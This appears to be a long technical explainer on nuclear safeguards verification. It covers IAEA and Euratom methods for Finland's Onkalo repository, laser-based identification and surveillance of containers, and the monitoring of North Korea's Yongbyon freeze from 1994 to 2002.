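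Rimppi's *Non Destructive Assay of Spent Nuclear Fuel* describes a rack that holds both instruments in the storage pool. Between 2017 and 2025, Finnish campaigns measured 155 assemblies with a good range of initial enrichments, from 1.9 to 4.4 per cent. Routine operation will be much faster. A canister for most Finnish fuel types holds 12 assemblies, so at the planned maximum of 60 canisters a year, inspectors would need results for up to 720 assemblies, or about two a day. An unattended version of the tomograph was still in final development in mid-2025 and had not yet been authorised.

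### Onkalo in late 2026

Finland's repository, Onkalo, is at Olkiluoto on the west coast and belongs to Posiva, which the power producers TVO and Fortum own. According to Posiva's *Historiallinen päätös* (2026), the government granted an operating licence on 22 October 2026, the first in the world for the disposal of spent fuel. The licence covers up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium in about 3,300 canisters. If about 1 per cent of the fuel is plutonium, an average canister will contain about 20 kilograms of plutonium, or 2.5 significant quantities.

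Disposal did not begin when the licence was granted. STUK still has to inspect the facility, and Posiva gave no detailed schedule, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). In August, Posiva's chief executive had called readiness by the end of 2026 an "ambitious goal" (World Nuclear News, *Finnish regulator gives positive decision on used fuel repository*). Joule Post expects disposal to begin in the first half of 2027.

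In November, Posiva moved a transport cask, empty for the test, about three kilometres from the interim store to the encapsulation plant for the first time and docked it to the cell where remote equipment will handle the fuel. World Nuclear News' *Posiva completes test transport at encapsulation plant* (2026) reported that a second trial would follow and that the facilities had not yet entered service. Safeguards for burial have therefore been tried only in rehearsals and with prototypes, not on a canister of spent fuel.

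Delays in Finland have given inspectors more time. Ames, Barroso Junior and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Safeguards Objectives for the Encapsulation Plant and Geological Repository in Finland*, expected both facilities to be operating by 2025. The IAEA, Euratom and STUK used the design period to plan measuring points and cable routes before builders poured the concrete. The project will outlast any equipment they install. Demokraatti's *Posivalle vihreää valoa* (2026) reports that the licence runs to the end of 2070, but Posiva expects to continue disposal until the 2120s.

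Sweden is some years behind. Joule Post reports that work on the Swedish repository at Forsmark began in January 2025. The IAEA said in 2025 that licensing was continuing and that construction of the encapsulation plant should start in 2028.

The task is harder in Sweden because it plans to ship its fuel after welding it into canisters. Finland's encapsulation plant is directly above its repository, so welded canisters only have to go down a shaft. Fuel from the Loviisa power station on the south coast makes a long journey to the plant, but it travels before welding, so inspectors can still measure the assemblies when they arrive. Sweden's canisters would be welded at Oskarshamn and shipped along the coast to Forsmark. If the record is broken at sea, inspectors can't measure the assemblies the same way, because they are already sealed inside a canister. Finch and colleagues suggest on-board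 cameras, location tracking, a battery-powered neutron detector that can run for more than eight weeks without service, and two independent seals on each transport cask.

### Clearing a canister for welding and burial

At most spent fuel stores, inspectors can review images weeks after an event. At Onkalo, that would be too late, because the canister could be underground by then. The IAEA and Euratom are developing the Near Real Time System, which is meant to finish the review before each step that is hard to reverse. *Near Real Time System (NRTS) for Safeguards Data Evaluation* (Alessandrello, Ariciogullari et al., 2024) describes how it works.

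Suppose the operator declares that 12 named assemblies will go into a particular canister on Tuesday. The system collects data from unattended instruments along the route and compares them with the declaration. It checks whether the transport cask arrived with its seals intact, whether 12 assemblies moved from the cask into the canister, and whether anything left the handling cell another way. If everything agrees, the software notifies the IAEA, Euratom, STUK and the operator, and welding can go ahead. There is another check before workers place the canister in the rock. Inspectors have to act only at these decision points or when something does not match.

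By mid-2025 the IAEA had a first prototype. Its hardest requirement may be a low rate of false alarms. If each canister has to pass ten independent checks and each check has a 1 per cent chance of an innocent mismatch, the chance of at least one mismatch is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6 per cent

At 60 canisters a year, nearly six would have to wait for an inspector. If the chance of a false alarm per check were 0.1 per cent, fewer than one a year would have to wait. But if developers achieved this by making the checks more tolerant, the software would also miss more tampering. Murtezi, Zein and colleagues note that disposal will run in continuous campaigns of several days, so late approvals would interrupt the operator's work. That will put pressure on inspectors to clear doubtful cases quickly.

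### Telling one canister from another

The approval applies to one particular canister, so inspectors need to know that the same one goes into the rock. An engraved number on the outside would be simple, but it could encourage corrosion in a shell that has to last for at least 100,000 years. Weight, heat and radiation are poor ways to tell canisters apart, because operators will choose the fuel for each one so that all are much alike.

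Finch and colleagues compare three other methods, including a patch of clear adhesive containing reflective particles, similar to tags that have aged badly in earlier tests. Another is a tungsten plate between the canister's iron and copper lids, with a pattern of holes that a gamma detector can read from outside. The detector relies on radiation from the fuel, so readings take longer as that radiation fades.

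The third method looks the most practical. The manufacturer cuts small notches into the inner surface of the copper lid, and an ultrasonic reader travels around the rim to record their pattern. The copper flows differently in each weld, adding a random pattern that makes the canister hard to copy. A reading should take about five minutes, and the developers estimated that two scanners, one at the encapsulation plant and one at the repository, would cost €20,000. Only a laboratory version existed when Finch and colleagues wrote, and the scanner needs water or a similar medium between it and the copper.

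Whichever method they use, inspectors still depend on tomography, and on the record of what happened to the fuel from the time it left the pool until the container was welded shut, for evidence of what the container holds.

### Fuel leaving the repository and undeclared tunnels

At Onkalo, workers will place canisters of spent fuel in some tunnels while excavating others and bringing broken rock to the surface. An operator could try to hide a canister in a load of rock, which would shield the canister's radiation and is itself naturally somewhat radioactive. Finch and colleagues consider no single detection method sufficient, so they recommend several independent instruments at every entrance. Pairs of radiation detectors could show which way a source is moving, and a weighbridge could reveal an unexpectedly heavy load.

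Someone might also dig a new entrance. Unlike a building, a repository has no walls that inspectors can examine, only surrounding rock with no clear edge. The IAEA's solution is a restricted zone around the repository where the state may not excavate. The state declares the zone's boundaries, and inspectors check the surface and the underground plans. They can compare the tunnels with the design information during construction, and satellite images may show new buildings or heaps of rock.

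Seismic sensors can detect excavation, according to the IAEA. Blasting sends sound waves through granite at roughly 5.5 kilometres a second. If one sensor registers them 20 milliseconds before another, the blast was about 110 metres closer to the first, and several sensors can locate it. While the repository is operating, inspectors have to distinguish undeclared blasts from the many declared ones. Boring machines are quieter than explosives and harder to detect. The IAEA and several states have also studied muon imaging for finding cavities in the rock, but so far only in computer simulations.

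After a repository closes, there will be no open tunnels to monitor and no legitimate excavation to interfere with sensor readings. Tunnelling through hundreds of metres of rock would take months or years, so even infrequent checks could reveal it, but it will be difficult to continue those checks for centuries.

### When a canister's record breaks before burial

Suppose two cameras fail for three hours while a canister is at the encapsulation plant, and the other instruments cannot rule out that someone exchanged the fuel. The inspectors' options then depend on how far the canister has got.

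| Where the fuel is | How to restore the evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| In a transport cask | measure each assembly again at the encapsulation plant | delay |
| In a canister with its lid unwelded | lift the assemblies out and measure them | time in the handling cell |
| In a welded canister above ground | cut the canister open | extra handling and a ruined canister |
| In its hole in the rock | bring the canister up and cut it open | wet clay may have swollen around it |
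| Behind a sealed tunnel | excavate | possible damage to barriers around other canisters |

Only the first case has a clear solution. Rimppi explains that a tomograph at the encapsulation plant could measure fuel again if inspectors lost continuity of knowledge during transport. Finland may measure the Loviisa fuel there even without such a loss, because its journey is much longer. Murtezi and colleagues have analysed fallback options for when the inspectorates cannot approve the next step, but it is still unresolved what to do about a doubtful canister after welding. Inspectors could insist on retrieving and opening it, try to measure it from outside, or accept it on the remaining evidence.

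Measuring a canister from outside is the least disruptive option, but it has the same weaknesses as measuring a cask from outside. A neutron count or a weight could show that the canister was not empty, but not that all 12 assemblies were complete.

Accepting the canister may be reasonable if the other evidence is strong, for example if the gap was too short for anyone to remove an assembly or if radiation detectors worked throughout. But a known policy of acceptance would give an operator a reason to cause failures. Opening a random quarter of the doubtful canisters would not deter operators much either. One canister contains about 2.5 significant quantities, so an operator might need to divert fuel from only one, and there would be a 75 per cent chance that inspectors did not open it.

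Opening every doubtful canister would remove that incentive, and it may be practical while the canisters are above ground. If one record in a thousand failed beyond repair, Posiva would have to open three or four canisters in about a century. Opening a canister exposes workers to radiation and carries some risk of damaging the fuel. It is also unfair to an honest operator if the fault was in the inspectors' own camera. Opening is harder to justify once a canister is in the rock, because retrieval could harm the clay and rock that are supposed to contain the waste.

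The best protection is therefore to hold each canister above ground until inspectors have cleared it. At 60 canisters a year, the plant finishes one about every six days. A buffer store with room for ten would give inspectors up to two months to resolve a problem before production had to stop. A smaller store would save the operator money, but inspectors would have to decide sooner.

Who would pay for opening a canister depends partly on what the parties agree beforehand. Under INFCIRC/153, each side bears its own costs. The Agency reimburses a state or operator for extraordinary expenses that result from a specific Agency request, but only if it agreed to in advance. Without such an agreement, the operator could have to pay for a fault in equipment it does not own. Demokraatti reports that TVO and Fortum are responsible for Posiva's finances, so they, and probably their electricity customers,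 would bear the cost. After closure, responsibility for the fuel passes to the Finnish state, which would take over any doubtful canister and the records that Posiva must preserve.

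## Laser mapping and 3D scanning

Containers, like seals, can be identified by their random features. Molten metal sets differently in every weld, and handling leaves dents and scratches. A laser scanner can record these surface features, so inspectors can recognise a container without attaching anything to it. Other laser scanners record the shape of a whole room or detect objects that enter a chosen area.

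| What inspectors want to know | Scale of measurement | What they compare |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the same container, and has anyone cut it open? | micrometres | a scan of a weld or surface with an earlier scan |
| Has this room changed? | millimetres | a 3D model of the room with an earlier model or the declared design |
| Has anything entered this area? | centimetres | the positions of objects with boundaries drawn in software |

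For rooms and boundaries, a scanner times a pulse of light on its way to an object and back:

distance = speed of light × time ÷ 2

Light covers about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a pulse returns from a wall 30 metres away after 200 nanoseconds. An accuracy of 3 centimetres requires timing to 0.2 nanoseconds. Micrometre accuracy would require timing about 30,000 times finer, so scanners for fine relief use triangulation instead. They project a line of laser light onto the metal, and a camera photographs the line from one side. A bump in the metal displaces part of the line in the picture. If the laser points straight down and the camera is 30 degrees to one side, a bump 0.1 millimetres high displaces the line by

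0.1 × sin 30° = 0.05 mm

### Matching a weld to its record

*A Laser Range Imaging System for Verifying the Identity and Integrity* proposes using a laser line to scan the weld that closes a metal container. Software joins the successive profiles into a "range image", in which every point has a height instead of a colour. Inspectors make one image as a reference and another at each later check.

No inspector can hold a scanner in exactly the same position twice, so the software first has to align the two images. It can find corresponding points in both, then shift and rotate one image until the points coincide. The method in *Container Weld Identification using Portable Laser Scanners* (2015) removes the effects of misalignment from the height data, reduces the data to a compact signature and correlates this with the signatures on file.

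Suppose a signature consists of only four heights, measured from their average in hundredths of a millimetre. The reference is 2, −1, −3, 2, and a new scan gives 2, −1, −2, 1. The correlation is the sum of the products of matching heights, divided by a factor that corrects for the overall size of the relief:

(4 + 1 + 6 + 2) ÷ √(18 × 10) ≈ 0.97

A perfect match scores 1, and a different weld with heights −1, 3, −2, 0 would score 0.06. Real signatures have far more heights, and the software compares them at different offsets in case the two scans began at different points along the weld.

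Inspectors then need a threshold. At 0.9, the software would reject a genuine weld that rust had brought down to 0.8. At 0.5, it would accept that weld, but another weld or a careful copy would also have a better chance of passing. The number of records matters too. If two different welds match by accident once in 10,000 comparisons, and the software searches 2,000 records for a match, the chance of at least one false match is

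1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 18 per cent

It is therefore safer to ask the operator which container this is, and compare the scan with that one record.

The 2015 paper reports micrometre accuracy and a test on "hundreds of welds" with no false matches and no false rejections. If there were 300 welds, each scanned twice, the result would still be compatible with a false rejection rate of up to 1 per cent, or 20 containers wrongly rejected in a store of 2,000. The evidence on accidental matches is stronger, because 300 welds make 44,850 different pairs. The method also assumes that nobody can copy a weld's structure. The test did not establish this, because it only compared ordinary welds with one another.

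The correlation depends only on differences in height, so pitting would affect it, but rust that lowers the whole surface evenly would not. Repainting fills in fine relief, and sandblasting removes it. An operator who has to repaint a container should therefore tell inspectors beforehand, so that they can observe the work in person or with a camera and make a new reference scan afterwards. Otherwise they could not connect the repainted container to the old record.

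### Uranium cylinders on the move

At enrichment plants, workers repeatedly move steel cylinders of uranium hexafluoride between storage and process areas. The Laser Item Identification System (L2IS) identifies each cylinder by the microscopic relief of its surface. A barcode can also identify a cylinder, but an operator can copy the label or move it to another cylinder.

*Laser based Monitoring of UF6 cylinders* (2009) describes the system after a year of field testing. An inspector uses a portable unit to scan the cylinders that the operator intends to feed into the plant over the coming months. A fixed unit then scans every cylinder that passes through a transfer corridor, with no inspector present. If a cylinder that the inspector did not scan comes through, the fixed unit will find no record of it. Video cameras cover the same corridor, and the system can display data from the cylinders'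 electronic seals, including when someone opened them.

The developers found that the surface pattern survived "extreme environmental conditions". This is encouraging for cylinders that spend years outdoors, but it does not show that the pattern would survive a deliberate attempt to alter it. The location of the fixed unit is also critical. The unit has to cover all types of cylinder and detect non-standard containers, and it cannot register anything that leaves by another route.

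A match identifies the cylinder, not the uranium inside. An operator could empty a cylinder, refill it with depleted uranium and send it back through the corridor with its surface unchanged. The L2IS team therefore planned to combine its data with weight and radiation measurements. *An unattended verification station for UF cylinders* describes a long field trial at a fuel fabrication plant that compared two ways of measuring the contents through the steel, on over 200 cylinders of a common type. Together with L2IS, such a station could link each measurement to a particular cylinder, and a large change in the contents would then need an explanation.

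### Casks in Canada and Romania

Gao and Desta (2016), in *Enhancement of Safeguards Efficiency for CANDU Spent Fuel in Canada*, counted more than 2,000 stationary dry storage containers of one type in Canada, with more arriving every week. Inspectors applied metal and COBRA seals to them and recorded the pattern of radiation outside each one. Gao, of the Canadian regulator, and Desta, of the IAEA, considered routinely fitting and checking seals unsustainable in the longer term. They expected Laser Mapping for Containment Verification (LMCV) to replace the metal seals.

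In 1989, the European Commission's support programme for the IAEA took on a project to identify items by their surface relief. In the United States, Refalo, of the Westinghouse Savannah River Company, described a plan to X-ray the closure welds of containers. The plan proved too expensive, partly because it would have needed two systems. A simpler proposal, made to the IAEA, was to map the welds with a laser sensor.

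A weld used as a seal needs no battery and cannot be knocked off by accident, and opening the lid means cutting through it. According to the IAEA, a change in the weld's profile would indicate that someone had opened the container. Like a metal cap seal, however, the weld does not record when the container was opened.

A scan of the weld also leaves out the rest of the container. For flasks that carry mixed plutonium-uranium oxide fuel, *Containment Verification Using 3D Laser Technology* proposes that inspectors map the entire surface at a lower resolution and the welds at a higher one. This works for a flask that stands in the open, but in a crowded store the scanner may not reach the base and part of the wall.

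Inspectors used LMCV to verify casks in Canada in 2024, eight years after Gao and Desta's paper. The IAEA also continued to test it at a store in Romania, and by mid-2025 the system was available for verification. The Agency's report does not give the number of casks or an error rate. A false rejection would be more troublesome for casks than for uranium cylinders, because inspectors cannot easily open a cask to check it. They would have to rely on the remaining seal and the radiation pattern. Gao and Desta proposed replacing only the metal seals, and the radiation pattern remains useful because it is the only one of these checks that depends on the cask's contents.

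### Comparing a plant with its design

Design information verification means checking a plant against its declared design. Inspectors used to do this mostly with blueprints, their own eyes and simple hand-held instruments, which is hard in a plant with kilometres of pipework. In *Modern Safeguards Tools for Efficient and Effective Design Information Verification*, Jung, Lebrun and colleagues describe the 3D laser range finder, which the Joint Research Centre developed for this work from a 2002 prototype.

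The check has three stages:

1. Inspectors scan the room from several positions, and software combines the scans into a reference model with millimetre accuracy.
2. They compare the model with the operator's drawings. If there is no computer model of the design, they can measure pipe diameters, tank heights and other distances in the reference model.
3. At a later visit, they scan the room again. The software produces a displacement map, which shows how far each surface has moved, and highlights changes above a threshold that the inspector sets.

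The later scans don't have to come from the same positions, or even from the same type of scanner. The threshold does have to allow for measurement error. If each scan has a typical error of 2 millimetres, the difference between two scans has a typical error of

√(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8 mm

With a threshold of three times that, about 8.5 millimetres, errors alone would still push roughly 2,700 of every million points over it. These points would be scattered at random, whereas a new pipe would appear as a continuous strip.

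The IAEA used the range finder at the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in Japan. At such a plant, the reference model is most valuable if inspectors make it before operation begins, because radiation will later keep people out of many rooms. At Onkalo, inspectors have used laser scanning since 2014. They record each tunnel section with precise static scanners after excavation, then check for later changes with faster mobile ones, according to *A Decade of 3D Laser Scanning for Design Information Verification* (Sanchez-Belenguer, Wolfart and colleagues, 2025). A mobile scanner has to calculate its own position as it moves. According to LIDAR Magazine, the Joint Research Centre's version does this while mapping its surroundings in real time.

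Scanning can also save work in stores where few containers move. *The Application of 3D Laser Scanning Techniques for the Efficient Safeguarding* considers large stores of natural, depleted and reprocessed uranium. If a comparison of scans shows that 30 of 5,000 containers have moved, inspectors can start with those, but they still have to sample the others in case someone has emptied a container without moving it.

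The main practical difficulty is that objects block the scanner's view of other objects. A tank may hide the pipes behind it, leaving a blank area in a scan from one side. More scans can fill most of these gaps, but no laser can show what is behind a solid wall. Jung and colleagues describe ground-penetrating radar as one way to look further. It can reach up to 15 metres in dry granite or concrete, but sometimes less than one metre in wet clay. Infrared cameras can reveal warm pipes behind a wall. Portable X-ray instruments can identify most alloys within seconds, which helps if a pipe has the declared shape but is made of an undeclared metal. Even with all these tools, inspectors could miss a change in how the operator uses the plant, since a different chemical process may use the same pipes.

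An accurate 3D model is close to a complete set of construction drawings, so operators may object to letting it leave the site, because it could help a competitor or a saboteur. Inspectors can instead keep the model in a sealed cabinet at the plant and take away only the list of changes. In other settings, lasers may be less intrusive than cameras. Oak Ridge National Laboratory designed its Laser-Based Item Monitoring System for places where proprietary information rules out video, according to AZoOptics' *Laser-Based Item Monitoring System Offers Alternative to Video Surveillance*.

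### From LASSY to the Laser Curtain

Weld scans and 3D models compare conditions at two moments. Monitoring the time between them requires a laser that runs continuously. An early attempt was the Modular Laser Surveillance System (LASSY), which the European Commission's support programme took on in June 1987. It was meant for spent fuel pools, where a laser swept the space above the stored fuel and an assembly being removed would interrupt the beam.

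The current system, the Laser Curtain for Containment, monitors dry stores. Sequeira, Wolfart and colleagues developed it with German stores in mind (*Laser Curtain for Containment and Tracking*, 2021). Germany expected to have more than 1,000 casks in storage by 2027, which would then hardly move for decades. Each cask would have two seals, so inspectors would have to check and replace more than 2,000 seals in narrow gaps between radioactive casks.

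The curtain consists of rotating laser scanners mounted on the walls, often on existing camera mounts. Each scanner has 32 beams, one above another, and scans the hall 5 to 20 times a second. It has a maximum range of 200 metres and is accurate to 3 centimetres. A computer at the store combines the data from all the scanners into one 3D picture, which inspectors divide into zones. A zone can be as small as the parking place of one cask, and separate zones higher up can cover the crane.

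When an object above a chosen size enters a zone, the system records the time, the zone and the laser data, and can trigger a camera. If the operator declares that a new cask will go to a particular parking place, the system should register it at the entrance, in the receiving area, along the aisle and at that place, in that order, and nowhere else. A mock-up with four scanners monitored 48 zones. The scanners supply their own light, so unlike a camera, they would still work if the lamps were switched off.

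The beams leave gaps, however. If the 32 beams were evenly spread over their 40-degree field of view, neighbouring beams would be about 1.3 degrees apart. At 30 metres, the gap between them would be

30 × tan 1.3° ≈ 0.68 m

A cask several metres high would cross many beams, but a small tool could pass between two. Casks also block a scanner's view of other casks, so a hall needs scanners in several places. A size limit high enough to filter out maintenance workers will also filter out a person who has come to drill into a cask.

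For a field trial at the German store in Gundremmingen, Sequeira and colleagues planned to use four scanners to cover one hall and the entrance, and estimated that a second hall would need two more. The IAEA authorised the laser curtain for use worldwide in 2023 and regards it as an efficient alternative to sealing each cask. By the end of 2024, it was installed at five facilities in four states, including a new installation in Finland, and the IAEA had completed field testing at one German store. The IAEA's report gives no rate of false alarms or missed intrusions.

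Replacing seals with a curtain also means that one failure can affect every cask in the hall. In a hall of 100 casks with two seals each, a broken seal raises doubts about one cask, which still has its other seal. If the curtain's computer stops, the doubts extend to all 100. Cameras could provide the second layer that dual C/S requires, but only if they have their own power and also record when the curtain does not trigger them. After a long failure, inspectors could scan the lid welds to confirm that the same casks were still there and closed, provided they had made reference scans before relying on the curtain.

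## The Yongbyon freeze, 1994 to 2002

In October 1994, North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze five nuclear facilities, four of them at Yongbyon, a complex about 100 kilometres north of Pyongyang. Until North Korea ended the freeze in December 2002, the IAEA used seals and cameras mainly to establish that the facilities stayed shut. Their usual purpose is to keep an earlier measurement of nuclear material valid. Monitoring a shutdown is easier in one respect, because inspectors can see that a reactor is idle without knowing how much plutonium the country has.

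### Missing plutonium and the unloading of the reactor

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. In its initial report that May, it declared about 90 grams of plutonium, according to public accounts cited in GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998). North Korean officials said it came from reprocessing some defective fuel rods on a single occasion. The IAEA analysed the plutonium and the reprocessing waste and found that they did not match, as they should have if they came from the same fuel. It concluded that North Korea had reprocessed fuel several times since 1989.

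The IAEA asked to visit two sites that seemed to be linked to nuclear waste storage. North Korea (officially the Democratic People's Republic of Korea, or DPRK) refused, and in April 1993 the Agency's Board of Governors found it in non-compliance, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*.

Over the following year, North Korea allowed inspectors to do little more than maintain their seals and cameras. At the reprocessing plant, the cameras stopped at times between February 1993 and March 1994, and inspectors found broken seals, so they had to take samples and map the gamma radiation at selected points. The first results gave no sign that the plant had reprocessed recently irradiated fuel. The IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994), the first of several yearly reports with this title, describes these checks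 and the more serious loss of evidence that followed at the reactor.

The reactor, a small graphite-moderated one with an electrical output of 5 megawatts, had been running since 1986. North Korea said the roughly 8,000 fuel rods in the core were the reactor's first. If so, nearly all the plutonium the reactor had made was still inside them. But if the operator had secretly replaced fuel in 1989, North Korea might have kilograms of undeclared plutonium.

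The rods could have shown which account was true, provided inspectors knew where each one had been. A rod's irradiation depends on its position in the core as well as on how long it stayed there. If neutrons were half as intense at the edge as at the centre, then

8 years × 0.5 = 4 years × 1.0

and an original rod from the edge would look much like a replacement from the centre. The IAEA therefore wanted to select certain rods as they came out, keep them apart from the others and secure them for later measurement. It had explained this to North Korea in February 1993.

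On 12 May 1994, North Korean officials told the IAEA that they had already begun unloading the fuel rods. An Agency team spent three days in late May trying to agree on a procedure, and concluded that at the current pace the chance to select and secure rods would be gone within days. The IAEA then offered three options and said that there was no technical or safety reason to reject any of them. It found that North Korea's own proposal would not have shown whether this was the first core. By early June the chance was gone, and the IAEA called the situation "irreversible". The rods were still in the country and inspectors could watch over them, but much of the evidence of where in the core they had come from was lost before any freeze began.

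### The Agreed Framework

Former US president Jimmy Carter visited North Korea in June 1994, and talks between the United States and North Korea followed. The two governments signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October. North Korea agreed to freeze its "graphite-moderated reactors and related facilities" within one month and to give the IAEA "full cooperation" in monitoring the freeze. In return, the United States would arrange for two light-water reactors, with a target date of 2003, and for 500,000 tons of heavy oil a year in the meantime.

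North Korea was to dismantle the frozen facilities and send its spent fuel abroad later. It could also wait to settle the IAEA's questions about its past plutonium production until a significant portion of the light-water reactor project was complete, but it had to satisfy the Agency before the key nuclear components could arrive.

The IAEA had not signed the deal, but the UN Security Council asked it to monitor the freeze, and the Board of Governors agreed in November. According to the IAEA's 1995 report, the Agency understood the freeze to mean that the five facilities would not operate and that nobody would do construction work there or on new related facilities. Operators could do maintenance or move material and equipment only while inspectors watched or under other Agency arrangements.

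The IAEA and North Korea never agreed on the legal basis for monitoring the freeze. The IAEA held that the 1992 safeguards agreement was still in force and that the freeze added to it. North Korea accepted inspectors at the frozen facilities only because of the Agreed Framework with the United States, so in its view their rights there would end if that deal ended.

### The five facilities

Inspectors visited all five facilities between 23 and 28 November 1994 and confirmed that operation and construction had stopped.

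| Facility | What had to stop | Main monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 5-megawatt reactor, Yongbyon | operation, and any reprocessing of its spent fuel | seals, cameras, checks on the spent fuel |
| Fuel rod fabrication plant, Yongbyon | operation | seals on equipment and material, inspections |
| Radiochemical Laboratory (reprocessing plant), Yongbyon | operation, and construction of a second process line | seals, cameras, short-notice inspections, later motor sensors |
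| 50-megawatt reactor, Yongbyon | construction | photographs, a few visits a year |
| 200-megawatt reactor, Taechon | construction | photographs, a few visits a year |

The unfinished reactors were the easiest to monitor. Inspectors photographed them at the start of the freeze, then returned a few times a year and compared new photographs with the old ones. Any new construction would still be visible at the next visit, so inspectors did not have to be present when it happened.

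The mixer-settlers at the reprocessing plant, which separate plutonium from uranium and fission products, were the hardest equipment to monitor. North Korean officials said they had to run these machines regularly to keep them in working order, in case the Agreed Framework collapsed. The IAEA allowed a short run each month with inspectors watching. It also made short-notice inspections, but GAO reported that the Agency could not be sure the operator kept within the limit.

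Motors, unlike concrete, leave little visible trace once they stop. Weekly surprise inspections at random times would have overlapped with a secret 24-hour run only about one time in seven, and the operator would still have had 20 minutes to an hour of warning, enough to switch the motors off. The IAEA's solution was a set of sensors that detected the motors' vibration and magnetic signals and recorded how long the motors ran. North Korea agreed to a demonstration in January 1996 and later to installation from October 1998, almost four years after the freeze began.

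The IAEA also kept inspectors at Yongbyon continuously, usually two and up to four at busy times. In an IAEA article of January 2003, Yousry Abushady, who headed the unit responsible for North Korea, recalled that they lived in a simple guesthouse and typically stayed for two weeks. On most days they visited more than one facility, after telling their hosts the evening before, and they also made surprise inspections. Fifteen cameras ran day and night.

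Because inspectors were on site, they could observe maintenance that would otherwise have left the Agency with unexplained broken seals. The IAEA's 1998 report also describes two North Korean requests that raised questions about what the freeze allowed. North Korea wanted to build an oil-fired boiler beside the 5-megawatt reactor and connect it to existing turbines and generators. The IAEA did not object, provided inspectors could visit the buildings. North Korea also planned to move 8,000 fresh fuel rods, a full load for the reactor, into a store in the reactor building, and described this as maintenance. The IAEA replied that the move was incompatible with the freeze. Having the fuel in the building would have allowed the operator to restart the reactor sooner.

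### Canning the spent fuel

The 8,000 or so spent rods lay in a pond beside the reactor. Their magnesium alloy cladding corrodes in water, so the US Department of Energy worked with North Korean staff to seal the rods in cans. News reports collected in the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 21 January 2004* (2004) estimated that the rods held 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium, or three to four significant quantities. At about 3 to 4 grams per rod, someone would have had to remove more than 2,000 rods to obtain one significant quantity.

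Before canning began, the IAEA asked North Korea to modify the storage racks slightly so that inspectors could seal the cans in place under water, according to the UN Security Council's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1996). Canning started in late April 1996 and was about 90 per cent complete by August 1997. By then the cans were under seal and cameras still covered them, according to the IAEA's 1997 report. Work stopped at North Korea's request in April 1998, with 97 per cent of the rods canned. North Korean officials linked completion of the canning to progress on the Agreed Framework. The canning teams finished in April 2000, apart from rods they could not retrieve.

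During canning, inspectors could check that the rods were irradiated fuel and not dummies, but North Korea did not allow them to measure the plutonium. This hardly affected monitoring of the freeze, since an intact seal on a can of genuine spent fuel was good evidence that nobody was reprocessing it. But the measurement mattered a great deal to the dispute about the past. The IAEA had planned to make it while the rods were being moved into the cans, and doing it later could mean opening the cans again.

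Some of the evidence was also decaying. Inspectors can estimate when fuel was in a reactor partly from short-lived isotopes such as caesium-134, which has a half-life of about two years. After eight years, the amount left is

0.5^(8/2) ≈ 6 per cent

GAO reported that inspectors would eventually have to cut into the rods to work out their history, which would be far more complex and expensive.

### What North Korea refused

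The IAEA also wanted to install instruments in the reprocessing plant's liquid waste tanks to record the level and density of the contents. Complex piping that inspectors could not reach connected the tanks to the rest of the plant, so operators might pump waste out or dilute it without touching anything that a seal or camera covered. The waste was evidence of how much fuel the plant had processed before 1992, and altering it would also have breached the freeze. North Korea said the valves were closed, but inspectors could not verify this. It refused the instruments throughout, as well as any sampling at places in the plant that the Agency chose.

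In September 1995, the IAEA gave North Korea a paper listing the information it had to preserve. North Korean officials considered the requirements excessive and said that they should depend on progress with the light-water reactors. A paper the officials presented in 1996 left out the waste sites and a pilot plant that, they said, had made the reactor's first core and had since been dismantled. The IAEA's 2001 report describes a small advance. Inspectors had seen some technical records, although North Korea would not let them put the records under seal.

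Access to other buildings at the frozen sites was another long dispute. North Korea had left some technical buildings out of the freeze in 1994, saying they now served other purposes. Inspectors wanted to check this from time to time, but North Korea would consider visits only case by case. It admitted them to some of the buildings only in the year before the 2001 report.

The Agency also lacked a complete inventory of parts for the unfinished reactors. North Korea presented about half the graphite blocks that the 50-megawatt reactor needed, and later a few more. It said that it had stopped making them in 1993. It did not allow sampling to determine whether the graphite was pure enough for a reactor. Although inspectors could photograph the unfinished buildings, they had no way to rule out that more parts existed elsewhere.

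By late 2000, the IAEA estimated that checking North Korea's initial report would take three to four years if North Korea cooperated fully. After 17 rounds of technical talks, North Korea had not agreed even to discuss a programme for this work.

### December 2002, day by day

In October 2002, the US government announced that North Korean officials had acknowledged a secret uranium enrichment programme. The international consortium building the light-water reactors suspended oil deliveries from December. North Korea responded by stopping foreign monitoring of how it used the oil, but it did not immediately restart the frozen facilities, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002).

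On 12 December, Ri Je Son (2002), head of North Korea's atomic energy department, wrote to tell the IAEA that his government was lifting the freeze. He asked the Agency to remove its seals and cameras from all nuclear facilities and warned that North Korea might otherwise act alone. Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's Director General, replied the same day. He asked North Korea to leave the equipment in place and proposed that experts meet to arrange a transition from monitoring the freeze to normal safeguards.

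Ri's second letter arrived on 14 December. He argued that the freeze came from an agreement with the United States and was therefore no business of the IAEA, and he invited its inspectors to be present and collect their equipment. ElBaradei answered that his staff needed time to decide which seals and cameras had to remain under the safeguards agreement. The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002), a report to the Board dated 30 December, describes what happened next:

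- **21 December:** North Korean staff cut most of the seals at the 5-megawatt reactor and interfered with the cameras. They also removed the equipment that safeguarded 20 damaged spent fuel rods in dry storage. The IAEA sent a list of the equipment that safeguards still required.
- **22 December:** They cut every seal at the spent fuel pond and disabled its cameras.
- **23 December:** They cut seals on equipment and large quantities of nuclear scrap at the fuel fabrication plant.
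- **23 and 24 December:** They removed seals and disabled cameras at the reprocessing plant, where the sealed material included a small amount of plutonium oxide powder. They told inspectors that the reactor would restart within one to two months.
- **26 December:** The IAEA asked for permission to reinstall its equipment and received no answer.
- **27 December:** Ri wrote that the inspectors' mission had ended and that they should leave. ElBaradei replied that the safeguards agreement required them to stay.
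- **28 December:** North Korean officials told the inspectors that there would be no response to ElBaradei's letter, and asked them to leave immediately.
- **31 December:** The last two inspectors were due to depart.

The Agency's fact sheet dates the cutting of the first seals to 22 December, but the report to the Board and an IAEA (2002) press release both give 21 December.

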